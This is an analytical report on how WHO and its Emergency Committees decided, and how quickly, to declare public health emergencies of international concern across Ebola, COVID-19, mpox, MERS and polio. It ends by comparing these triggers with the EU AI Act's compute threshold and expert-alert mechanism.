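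The definition does not support this argument, because it refers to a risk to "other States" and makes no exception for neighbours whose borders are easy to cross. Christopher Stokes, the general director of Doctors Without Borders, called it a "very strange argument" to say that an epidemic in three countries was not international. If spread between such neighbours did not count, the two patients who travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Kampala in May 2026 would not have been evidence of international spread either.

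Briand gave a better reason for delay. She told the Associated Press that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for poor countries. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that the world had reacted to the declaration by restricting travel instead of sending the people and money WHO had hoped for. The fear was realistic, since more than 40 countries went beyond WHO's advice on travel and trade. But the delay did not spare West Africa. Foreign mine workers were leaving and neighbouring countries were restricting travel while the epidemic grew, and treatment centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone had only a fraction of the beds they needed.

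In March 2015, Chan appointed six outside experts, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, to examine WHO's response. In its interim report that May, the panel wrote that it was "still unclear" why warnings from May to July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). In its final report, the panel identified several causes and called the delays "significant and unjustifiable" (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

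Some of the causes lay in the affected countries, where surveillance was poor, families hid patients, and some national authorities at first denied the extent of the outbreak. Guinea's health ministry gave WHO only confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Formenty believed officials wanted to reassure foreign staff in the mining industry. A government spokesman said Guinea had never tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

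Other causes lay within WHO. The panel found that experienced staff had sent warnings that either did not reach senior leaders or did not convince them, and that WHO was poorly suited to challenging its member states. The organisation was also short of capacity. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20 percent in 2013, and in June 2014 it was also dealing with polio and MERS.

The panel also listed the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009. An official accused of raising a false alarm has a personal reason to want more evidence next time, and may then declare a real emergency too late. The panel could not say how much this influenced Chan, and the emails from June 2014 are about governments and economies, not 2009.

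A second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, was harsher. One of its leaders, Ashish Jha, called the delay in sounding the alarm the "most egregious failure", according to The Week's *Ebola crisis*. The panel wanted to move the power to declare an emergency from the Director-General to a standing committee protected from political pressure.

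Four panels examined the epidemic, and all concluded that WHO's slowness was a significant factor in its spread, according to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a review of the lessons. But the recommendations they shared were mostly about capacity. Gostin's *Toward a Common Secure Future* found that the four consistently called for stronger national health systems, a consolidated WHO emergency service and more research, all of which would help however the criteria for declaring an emergency were worded.

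*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* proposes making a country's need for outside help, now one sub-question in Annex 2, a primary condition for a PHEIC. This condition would have pointed to an emergency by April 2014, when WHO staff in Guinea were asking for reinforcements. It would also make many small outbreaks in poor countries look like international emergencies, because those countries' health systems need help with most outbreaks.

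### Eastern Congo, 2018 and 2019

The Congolese health ministry declared an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu province on 1 August 2018. This time the response began before WHO declared an international emergency. Health workers started vaccinating people with an experimental vaccine within a week, and WHO sent large numbers of staff. Armed conflict and distrust of the authorities were the main obstacles, and in February 2019 attackers struck treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo.

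Tedros convened the Emergency Committee four times before he declared a PHEIC.

| Meeting | Cases so far | Situation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 | No known spread abroad | No PHEIC |
| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | Faster spread in some areas, none known abroad | No PHEIC |
| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 | Infected family had crossed into Uganda | No PHEIC |
| 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 | First case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border | PHEIC |

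In October the committee was deeply concerned but advised against declaring an emergency. The virus had not crossed a border, although the definition requires only a risk of international spread. WHO had rated the risk to the region "very high" since late September. In April the committee's chair, Robert Steffen, said that a declaration would bring no added benefit.

After cases appeared in Uganda in June, the committee could no longer argue that the disease had stayed in one country. It now accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but concluded that it did not meet all three criteria because formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. Preben Aavitsland, the acting chair, told reporters that a declaration had little to offer and could do considerable damage. Members feared that neighbouring countries would close their borders, which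 would have hurt the local economy and made it harder to reach patients.

This reasoning does not match the definition. The third criterion is whether an event potentially requires a coordinated international response, not whether a declaration would help, and WHO had been coordinating such a response for ten months.

The committee's defenders could point to Article 12, which requires the Director-General to consider the risk of interference with international traffic. They could also read the third part as asking whether an event needs more coordination than it already has. On that reading, a well-run response counts against declaring an emergency, and the Director-General would declare one only after the response had begun to fail.

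A man with Ebola reached Goma by bus on 14 July 2019, and the Emergency Committee met three days later. Goma has an international airport and close to two million people, so the danger had grown. But in June the event had already met the legal tests of being extraordinary and a risk to other states. The committee also complained that governments had not provided enough money and staff, despite its earlier requests. In June, WHO had received less than half the money it needed for the response up to July.

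The Congolese health minister, Oly Ilunga, accepted the decision but hoped it had not resulted from pressure by organisations that wanted to use it to raise funds. His suspicion fits Eccleston-Turner and Wenham's criticism that the intended effect of a declaration now matters more than the legal criteria. The shortage of money weighed in favour of a declaration in July, after the expected effects of declaring had weighed against it in June.

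The 2019 decisions also count against the Harvard and London panel's proposal. The panel had assumed that experts protected from politics would call for an emergency declaration sooner than a Director-General would. In 2018 and 2019 the experts advised against a declaration three times, and Tedros followed their advice each time. Like WHO's managers in 2014, the experts worried that countries would close their borders.

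### Bundibugyo virus, May 2026

On 5 May 2026 WHO's country office noticed social media reports of an unusual cluster of illness, according to WHO's *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026). The reports came from Mongbwalu, a mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. An unexplained illness that kills health workers would probably have met two of the Annex 2 criteria that day, even without a laboratory result. WHO learned of it from the public, much as it had learned of the Wuhan cluster in 2019.

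Confirmation took ten more days. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, which had the only laboratory in the country that could test for Bundibugyo virus. Standard tests in the region target the more common Zaire species, and Tedros said, in Anderson's report, that such a test had failed to detect the virus. On 14 May the Kinshasa laboratory analysed 13 blood samples, and on 15 May it confirmed Bundibugyo virus in eight of them, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). The government declared an outbreak the same day, and Uganda confirmed its first case.

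Tedros declared a PHEIC early on Sunday 17 May, after consulting both countries' health ministers. WHO published his reasons under each part of the definition.

The Director-General gave most space to why the event was extraordinary. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, clusters of deaths had appeared across several health zones, and at least four health workers had died. The two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that many infections had gone undetected. Fighting, mobile populations and a network of informal clinics made further spread likely. No vaccine or treatment was approved for the virus.

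For the second part, the risk to other states, he cited the Kampala cases and the trade and travel between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours. For the third, he said the response needed international coordination to establish the extent of the outbreak, improve surveillance and carry out control measures.

Tedros treated uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in 2014 a lack of reliable data had been one of the reasons for waiting. He acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the number of infected people and argued that the evidence pointed to an outbreak much larger than the official count.

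Acting on early data also led WHO to make a mistake. Its statement at first included a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, a city of more than 15 million people. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. A real case there would have been alarming, but the other evidence was strong enough to justify the declaration without it.

The outbreak was similar in size to the one in October 2018, when the committee considered 216 cases and advised against declaring an emergency. Tedros declared one in May 2026 with 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases. In 2018 there was an experimental vaccine and no known case abroad, which justifies some of the difference between the decisions. The rest reflects a different attitude to risk, since WHO rated the regional risk as very high in 2018 and as high in May 2026.

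### Declaring before the committee met

Tedros declared the emergency before convening a committee, which no Director-General had done in the eight earlier cases. "I did not do this lightly," he told the World Health Assembly in Geneva that week, according to EMJ's *79th WHA*. The committee agreed with him on 19 May. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said its aim was to support the decision and to decide whether there was an emergency.

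The legal basis dated from 2005, when Article 12 began allowing the Director-General to agree with an affected state that there is an emergency. The 2024 amendments to the relevant paragraph only added the higher level of a pandemic emergency. Khabook, on Völkerrechtsblog, credits the swift declaration partly to the framework that governments had spent years negotiating, but Chan could have relied on the same wording in 2014.

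Few people seem to have read the Regulations as allowing the Director-General to declare an emergency before the Emergency Committee advises. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel described the Director-General as declaring an emergency "upon the advice of an Emergency Committee". It proposed a list of pre-cleared experts so that the committee could meet sooner, but did not suggest that the Director-General act first. The Regulations can still be read as always requiring the committee's advice first.

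The faster route also depends on the agreement of the government concerned. Once the Congolese and Ugandan governments had agreed, Tedros needed nobody else's consent. Guinea's government was disputing WHO's figures in June 2014, so Chan might well have had to go through the committee. That would have added days, which does not explain the two months between her staff raising the idea and the declaration.

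One objection to declaring the 2026 emergency before the committee met is that it weakens the only outside check on the Director-General. Experts who meet two days after a public declaration must either agree or embarrass WHO in the middle of an epidemic, so their agreement counts for less than it would have beforehand. Tedros answered that the need was urgent, and the evidence was strong enough that a committee meeting on 16 May would probably have given the same advice. But since a committee can meet by video, the next Director-General who acts first may find it harder to argue urgency if the facts are less clear.

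Most public criticism was about detection. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the IHR, under which WHO supports countries' surveillance rather than replaces it. Tedros is right about the legal duty. The nine days between WHO's first signal and the laboratory's analysis resulted largely from distance and the use of the wrong test.

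Khabook directs the criticism back at the United States, which had cancelled about 80 percent of its aid agency's global health awards. Thousands of community health workers lost their jobs as a result, and many of them had served as an early warning system. When reporters asked whether the cuts had delayed detection, Tedros said it was too early to draw conclusions.

### Where the time went

In all three epidemics, the virus spread before anyone identified it, for about three months in Guinea and for some weeks or months in North Kivu in 2018. In Ituri it had probably been spreading for a couple of months, according to Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous pathogens. No decision by the Director-General can recover that time, which in 2026 was many times longer than the two days between confirmation and declaration.

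Skipping the committee saved only two more days, while teams were already investigating in Ituri, and did not bring the formal recommendations any sooner. The main gain was that governments and donors received a clear warning earlier, but it is hard to find any effect of the earlier warning on an epidemic that lasted for months.

A quick declaration did not bring the epidemic under control. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) reported a rise from 33 to 105 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in six days in late May, although some of these patients had fallen ill earlier and were only then getting test results. By 30 July WHO counted 3,605, and the outbreak was already the largest of Ebola recorded in the country. The total reached 5,794 by 26 August and had doubled by 17 November, according to WHO (2026).

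By those totals, laboratories confirmed about 81 new cases a day between 30 July and 26 August, and about 70 a day from then until 17 November. The response may have stopped the epidemic from accelerating, but it had not brought it under control. Better testing and backlogs make the August figure hard to interpret.

The response was slowest where it depended on new products and access to patients. A treatment trial began on 2 July. Health workers began receiving Ervebo, the vaccine for Zaire virus, on 27 August, although nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo virus, according to WHO (2026). Contact tracers were then reaching 82 percent of the 26,850 people they needed to follow. In November WHO still called insecurity the greatest obstacle.

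Uganda had the same virus and the same declaration, but it ended its outbreak after 20 cases. It had a working government in the affected areas, and hospitals could isolate patients. The conditions for responding explain far more of the difference between the two countries than the date of the declaration does.

The delay in declaring the West African emergency probably led to more deaths, but it is hard to say how many. About 94 percent of the cases came after Chan declared the emergency on 8 August 2014, so a response two months earlier would have met a far smaller epidemic. Yet large-scale help did not immediately follow the declaration. President Obama announced the deployment of up to 3,000 US troops in mid-September, more than five weeks later. A declaration in June might have brought that help sooner, or it might have prompted travel bans and little else while the outbreak still seemed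 distant to rich countries. The delay also weakened WHO's standing to object to the travel bans that countries imposed. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argues that governments had no patience for WHO's reproaches when WHO had not met its own obligations.

The 2019 declaration had the longest delay and perhaps the smallest effect. Nearly three-quarters of the cases had already occurred when it was made on 17 July. A week later, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response, and new cases fell over the following months. But the declaration's effect cannot be separated from that of other efforts, because the Congolese president replaced the leadership of the response within days of the declaration and health workers kept vaccinating, eventually reaching more than 300,000 people. The epidemic ended in June 2020.

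## Are the decisions consistent? COVID-19, mpox, MERS and polio

The three Ebola epidemics differed in size, place and available vaccines, so the unequal delays before their declarations do not prove that anyone treated similar cases differently. Other diseases allow a wider comparison. Up to and including the 2026 Ebola epidemic, Directors-General convened an Emergency Committee on twelve events and declared nine of them PHEICs. WHO's website lists eleven of the twelve.

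| Event | Committee first met | Outcome | PHEIC ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza H1N1 | 25 April 2009 | PHEIC, 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| MERS | 9 July 2013 | No PHEIC in ten meetings | – |
| Polio | 28 April 2014 | PHEIC, 5 May 2014 | Extended in May 2026 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | PHEIC, 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | PHEIC, 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
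| Yellow fever, Angola and DR Congo | 19 May 2016 | No PHEIC in two meetings | – |
| Ebola, Équateur province, DR Congo | 18 May 2018 | No PHEIC in one meeting | – |
| Ebola, eastern DR Congo | 17 October 2018 | PHEIC, 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | PHEIC, 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | PHEIC, 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, second emergency | 14 August 2024 | PHEIC, 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
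| Ebola, DR Congo and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | PHEIC, 17 May 2026 | Continuing in November 2026 |

Seven of the nine declarations came within about a week of the committee's first meeting, including one made two days before it. Experts can be gathered quickly, as the first committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Delays arose when a committee advised against declaring an emergency, or when the Director-General had not yet convened a committee.

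### The reasons that committees published

If committees apply the same test each time, their published reasons should refer to the same things. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) checked this in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* by reading all 66 statements from committee meetings up to the COVID-19 declaration. They recorded which parts of the PHEIC definition the committee relied on in each statement: an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through international spread, and the need for a coordinated international response. They also noted other factors, such as gaps in knowledge or an approaching mass gathering. They left out press conferences, where the answers depend on what journalists ask.

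Mullen and colleagues found that committees sometimes advised declaring an emergency without citing all three parts of the definition, and sometimes advised against it when the parts seemed to be present. In 2016, two committees considered mosquito-borne diseases, Zika and yellow fever, within four months of each other. Mullen and colleagues found that the statement from the first Zika meeting did not mention an extraordinary event, a risk to other states or a need for a coordinated response, yet the committee advised declaring an emergency. The yellow fever committee saw a risk to other states and wanted more international help, but advised against declaring an emergency. The Director-General accepted that advice but called for "enhanced international support", according to PAHO (2016).

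Committees also differed in how they interpreted each part of the definition. For influenza, polio and Ebola in West Africa, it was enough that the event needed international coordination. For the small Ebola outbreak in Équateur in 2018, the committee reasoned that the response was already "rapid and comprehensive", so no emergency was necessary. Committees cited gaps in knowledge as one reason that influenza and Zika were extraordinary, but never did so for MERS or COVID-19, although both came from new viruses. The polio committee treated the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to continue its emergency, but the MERS committee did not cite it as adding to the risk of spread, although Saudi Arabia had most of the cases.

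Some of this inconsistency may come from how the statements were written rather than from the decisions. Mullen's team did not code Margaret Chan's own statement on Zika, issued on the day of the first meeting. In WHO's *Zika* (2016), she described the continuing spread of the virus in Latin America and the Caribbean, and ContagionLive's *Zika virus is no longer a public health emergency of international concern* (2016) quotes her as saying that "a coordinated international response is needed". The committee's statement lacked these two parts, among others.

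Coding such statements also takes judgment. Mullen and colleagues count the 2009 influenza committee as having found that the event met all three parts of the definition. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein, 2025) found no explicit mention in the same committee's declaration that the event was extraordinary. The earliest statements contain little information to code, and one from 2009 has only 217 words.

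Hemmat and colleagues covered 101 statements from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher read and coded every statement by hand, drawing the categories from the text, and the whole team agreed on the themes. They too found that committees applied the criteria inconsistently, but also that the explanations had improved. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards, and the first mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria openly and in detail.

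The improvement did not last through that emergency. When it ended in May 2023, WHO cited falling case numbers and a wish to move to long-term management, without a similar discussion of the three parts. Longer statements make a committee's reasoning easier to see, but different committees may still reason differently.

### MERS, a new virus without a declaration

WHO learned of MERS in September 2012, and Chan convened a committee the following July. The members asked for eight more days to consider the evidence, then advised that the situation was "serious and of great concern" but not a PHEIC. They repeated that conclusion at every later meeting.

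The MERS committee's hardest case came in 2015, when a traveller carried the virus to South Korea. The country reported 186 cases and 38 deaths, the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. The committee met in June and again on 2 September, when it expressed a "heightened sense of concern" but advised against declaring an emergency, according to ECDC's *IHR Emergency Committee alerts to continued and significant public health risks* (2015). It also warned that the whole world would remain at significant risk of further outbreaks until countries made more progress.

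The main reason for not declaring MERS an emergency was that it did not spread steadily from person to person in the community. People caught it from camels or, in larger numbers, in hospitals with poor infection control. Community spread is a sensible way to judge how far a virus might travel, but the definition does not require it, and even a chemical leak can qualify. A new virus that killed about a third of known patients and had reached another continent fits the words "extraordinary" and "risk to other States" at least as well as the Zika clusters did.

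The committee's forecast was nevertheless good. Health workers in South Korea stopped the outbreak, and the world has recorded roughly 2,600 cases of MERS since 2012. A declaration in 2015 might have done little except deter travellers. The decision not to declare an emergency can therefore seem right about the danger but hard to reconcile with the treaty. People who disagree about it may be using different standards.

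Zika ended differently from MERS because its emergency was mostly about whether the virus was causing microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. Doctors suspected the link in early 2016, but nobody had proved it. Chan declared the cluster of birth defects and neurological disorders an emergency, not the virus itself. Once researchers had established the link, the committee advised in November that Zika remained a lasting problem in need of "intense action" but was no longer a PHEIC (WHO's *Fifth meeting of the Emergency Committee* (2016)). Babies were still at risk, but the uncertainty that had made the event extraordinary was gone.

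### COVID-19: eight days in January 2020

When the COVID-19 committee met on 22 January 2020, the new coronavirus had already reached South Korea, Japan, Thailand and Singapore from China. Members disagreed, and Tedros asked them to continue the next day, when they were almost equally divided. The committee advised that it was too early to declare an emergency and instead asked the Chinese authorities for more data (Villarreal, 2022). Members also complained that the choice was "restrictive and binary", because the rules had no level between an emergency and no emergency. Tedros later also supported an intermediate level.

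The committee was due to meet again within ten days. Tedros reconvened it on 30 January, two days after the first reports of limited spread between people outside China, according to the timeline WHO later published. By then China had confirmed 7,711 cases, including 170 deaths, and 18 other countries had 83 cases (WHO, 2020). A week earlier the world total had been below 600. This time the committee agreed that there was an emergency, and Tedros declared it the same day.

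The evidence was much stronger on 30 January, but the definition requires only a risk to other states, and by 22 January infected travellers had already reached several. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts, also concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting.

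The panel was harsher about what followed the declaration, calling February 2020 a "lost month" in which most governments waited to see what would happen instead of testing, tracing contacts and securing supplies. It recommended that WHO base declarations on clear, published criteria and take a precautionary approach, especially to respiratory infections.

Tedros defended the timing in April 2020, telling reporters that WHO had sounded the alarm early. UN News (2020) noted that there had been just over 80 cases and no deaths outside China when he declared the emergency. This is a fair point about the warning other countries received, but it does not answer the panel's legal point, because a declaration made early in a pandemic can still come later than the definition allowed.

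The lost month is a reason not to put too much weight on the eight-day delay. If governments largely ignored the alarm for four weeks, they might also have ignored an earlier one. But the split in the committee may also have affected how they took the warning. Governments heard on 23 January that the experts thought it too early to call the outbreak an emergency, and a week later that it was one. Jee (2020), a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems to prepare quickly. Those countries had the most to lose from a mixed message.

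### Mpox in 2022 and 2024

Mpox, a relative of smallpox that causes fever and painful sores, had infected people in Central and West Africa for decades. In May 2022 it began to spread quickly in Europe and the Americas, mainly through sexual contact between men. The committee advised against declaring an emergency in June. At its second meeting, in July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. On 23 July Tedros declared a PHEIC anyway, the first time a Director-General had gone against a committee's view on whether there was an emergency.

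By then, 75 countries and territories had reported more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. Tedros went through the five matters that Article 12 requires him to consider. He said that the virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before, that the event met the three parts of the definition, and that many scientific questions remained unanswered. He noted that the committee had not reached consensus. WHO rated the risk as moderate worldwide but high in Europe. Tedros summed up by saying that the outbreak was spreading in new ways that experts understood too poorly.

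Members who opposed declaring an emergency argued that the disease was rarely severe and that most cases were in a few countries and in one social group, which health services could reach directly. Some feared that a declaration would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, particularly where homosexuality is a crime, and create demand for scarce vaccine among people at little risk. Supporters replied that the three conditions were met, that the official figures understated the outbreak, and that WHO had a duty to use every tool it had.

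Tedros had the better argument on the wording of the definition. It sets no threshold for severity, and an old disease that suddenly appears in dozens of new countries is extraordinary in the usual sense of the word. The majority's concern about stigma was serious, but it was a reason for careful recommendations and did not show that the event fell outside the definition. The majority's view had some basis, because the words "public health risk" leave some room to consider severity. By the committee's third meeting, some members were questioning whether the criteria were adequate for the decision.

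Another objection was that WHO raised the alarm only when mpox reached rich countries. Nigeria had been fighting an outbreak since 2017, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported thousands of suspected cases every year, but no Director-General had convened a committee. WHO could answer that a familiar disease in its usual area is not extraordinary. That follows the definition, but it also makes WHO less likely to treat an illness as an emergency in countries where outbreaks are constant.

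The second mpox emergency partly answered this complaint. In 2024 a newly identified strain was spreading from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo into neighbouring countries that had not reported mpox before. The Congolese authorities had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year. Africa CDC declared a continental emergency on 13 August. Tedros convened a committee the next day and, with its support, declared a PHEIC within hours. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, which argues for the African mechanism, notes that the membership of WHO's committees and their use of the criteria have often attracted scrutiny.

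Jean-Marie Okwo-Bele, who chaired the 2022 committee, was an ordinary member of the 2024 one, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The advice changed mainly because the outbreak was different. The new strain was thought to be more dangerous, children were among those dying, and the affected countries had few vaccines. These are good reasons to be more worried in 2024, but they concern severity and the need for help, which the definition mentions only indirectly.

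Tedros ended the second mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, after the committee had met five times and cases and deaths had fallen in the worst-affected countries. It had lasted nearly thirteen months, compared with less than ten for the first.

### Polio, an emergency since 2014

Chan declared polio a PHEIC on 5 May 2014, when the virus was spreading faster and across more borders after two quieter years. The committee found that the situation met all three parts of the definition. Because the world was close to eradicating the disease, even a modest number of exported infections could undo years of work. Under the recommendations that followed, countries exporting the virus were to vaccinate residents before they travelled abroad.

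The polio emergency was still in force twelve years later. In March 2026 the committee unanimously advised that polio remained a PHEIC and was not a pandemic emergency. At its forty-fifth meeting, on 14 May, it reviewed the situation in Afghanistan, Pakistan and four African countries (WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). The Director-General then extended the recommendations again, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

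The length of this emergency is hard to reconcile with the rule that temporary recommendations lapse at the second World Health Assembly after a declaration, which for polio was in May 2015. One defence is that each finding that the emergency continues is a new determination that restarts the period, but the limit would then never apply to any emergency that the Director-General wished to prolong. The recommendations for COVID-19 also outlasted the limit by about two years.

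Standing recommendations, which do not depend on an emergency, are the obvious alternative. WHO issued them for COVID-19 and mpox when it ended those emergencies, so that countries would still have advice during the move to long-term management (ASIL Insights, 2024). Polio seems suited to the same approach because it has a global programme, regular funding and target dates, and the committee knows the disease very well.

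Mullen and colleagues report that the polio committee supported keeping the emergency partly because of the risk of complacency just short of eradication. Ending the PHEIC could lead donors and governments to think the danger had passed. But the same argument would justify continuing the emergency until the last case, however many years that took, and it treats the PHEIC label as a means of keeping attention. The COVID-19 committee gave a similar reason at its fourteenth meeting, when it wanted to "maintain global attention".

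Other committees applied a stricter test when deciding whether an emergency should continue. The Zika committee moved the response to a long-term programme after nine months, although the threat persisted. The COVID-19 committee advised in May 2023 that the disease was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event", although people were still dying of it. By that test, it is hard to see how polio could remain unusual or unexpected through forty-five committee meetings.

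At least one PHEIC has been in force every day since 5 May 2014, which weakens the designation as a warning. A health minister cannot tell whether the situation has worsened just from knowing that an emergency is in force. The minister also has to know which disease it concerns, when WHO declared it and what WHO recommends. A law or contract that applied "during a PHEIC" without naming one would have been active for more than twelve years. Governments seem to have learned to treat polio separately, and new declarations over Ebola and mpox still made headlines.

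### The defence from likely effects

The main defence of these differences is that committees consider both the facts of an outbreak and whether a declaration would do more good, by bringing money and attention, than harm, by prompting border closures. If so, two outbreaks with similar facts can properly get different decisions, because a declaration would help in one place and do harm in the other.

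The expected effects of declaring an emergency explain several decisions better than the definition does. The Ebola committee of June 2019 saw little benefit and possible harm in declaring, and most of the mpox committee worried about stigma. But Jee expected the COVID-19 declaration to help WHO support weaker countries, and the polio committee feared losing attention. *To tier or not to tier*, a paper on the 2024 amendments, describes a long-running dispute over whether the power to declare is fundamentally technical or political. If it is political, we should expect some variation between decisions.

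The treaty only partly supports this defence. Article 12 lets the Director-General weigh likely border closures, but only in deciding whether an event *is* a PHEIC, and the definition does not require a declaration to be useful. Expected effects can help with doubtful facts, for example by showing that an outbreak will need international coordination. But the treaty does not allow the Director-General to use them as a fourth condition or to excuse an unmet one.

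The IHR also provide a separate way to address the harm a declaration might cause, through temporary recommendations. A committee that fears travel bans could advise a declaration and recommend against bans. This would be better than withholding the declaration if governments followed the recommendations. They often do not, as the Ebola bans of 2026 showed, which is why committees are tempted to withhold it.

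The committees also rarely forecast the effects of a declaration carefully. They have treated publicity as a benefit when they wanted money and as a danger when they feared panic, usually without estimating the size of either effect. Outsiders cannot check whether a committee misjudged the likely travel bans if it never recorded how many it expected.

Mullen and colleagues proposed that committees go through the three criteria one by one, giving the evidence for each and their interpretation of it. They also wanted training in the IHR and legal experts on the committees, which had none. Hemmat and colleagues also called for a standard interpretation of the criteria. Such guidance could settle whether a good existing response counts against declaring an emergency, or whether a virus has to spread steadily between people. A committee could still give its view of the likely effects of a declaration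 under a separate heading, so that the Director-General and the public could see how much those effects had influenced its advice.

Guidance would have helped the COVID-19 committee less in January 2020. Its members had the same definition and the same reports from China, but disagreed about how much they could infer about the coming weeks from a few hundred cases.

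## What the health record suggests for AI emergency triggers

Like the IHR, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act already sets triggers using a fixed line, a set of criteria, and an official who decides with advice from experts. It applies them to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The IHR's triggers respond to an event, such as a sick patient or a cluster of pneumonia, whereas the AI Act's triggers classify a model, often before anything has gone wrong. That classification gives the company that makes the model extra duties.

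### Three kinds of trigger in the EU AI Act

Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, lawmakers added a shortcut. They presume that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. This quantity, known as training compute, includes all the computation meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*.

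The EU's compute threshold is less strict than the IHR's list of four diseases. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but lets it argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A health ministry cannot make a similar argument about a smallpox case. However, the EU's two weeks can begin when the company learns that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts, whereas the IHR's 24 hours begin only after a government has assessed an event.

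The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It must consider seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces: the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values), the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users. Only business reach has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

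Annex XIII sets no number of criteria that, once met, obliges the Commission to act. It therefore works more like the five matters that the Director-General must weigh before declaring an emergency than like the IHR's four questions.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that an AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 90*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) states that a majority of the panel's members, so at least 31, must support an alert. The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

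| | IHR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | A single case of any of four diseases | More than 10^25 operations of training compute |
| Listed criteria | Four questions; two yeses require notification | Seven criteria; no set number |
| Judgment | The Director-General, whom an Emergency Committee advises | The Commission, which the scientific panel can alert |
| Result | Notification or a declaration of emergency | Extra duties for the model's developer |

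Unlike the IHR's Emergency Committee, the panel can raise an alarm without waiting for anyone to convene it on a particular danger. In 2014, almost all of the 138-day delay over Ebola passed before the committee first met.

### A line that aged within three years

The IHR's disease list is slow to change because the World Health Assembly has to amend it. The EU tried to avoid this problem in its AI Act by letting the Commission change the compute threshold itself. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

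The AI Act's compute threshold became outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that developers were about to take tens of models past it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold in the text of the Act was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026.

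A compute threshold that is not updated can cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. The legal definition of high-impact capabilities is tied to the most advanced models, so as those improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy but called it the most suitable measure for now. The Commission had also commissioned six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

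### A company threshold that includes forecasts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

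The IHR's definition of a pandemic emergency similarly treats a high risk of overwhelmed hospitals the same as hospitals that are already overwhelmed. The case for including forecasts is stronger for AI than for most diseases, because a developer chooses when to train its next model and can often predict roughly what the model will be able to do. The developer therefore has time to prepare before the danger exists.

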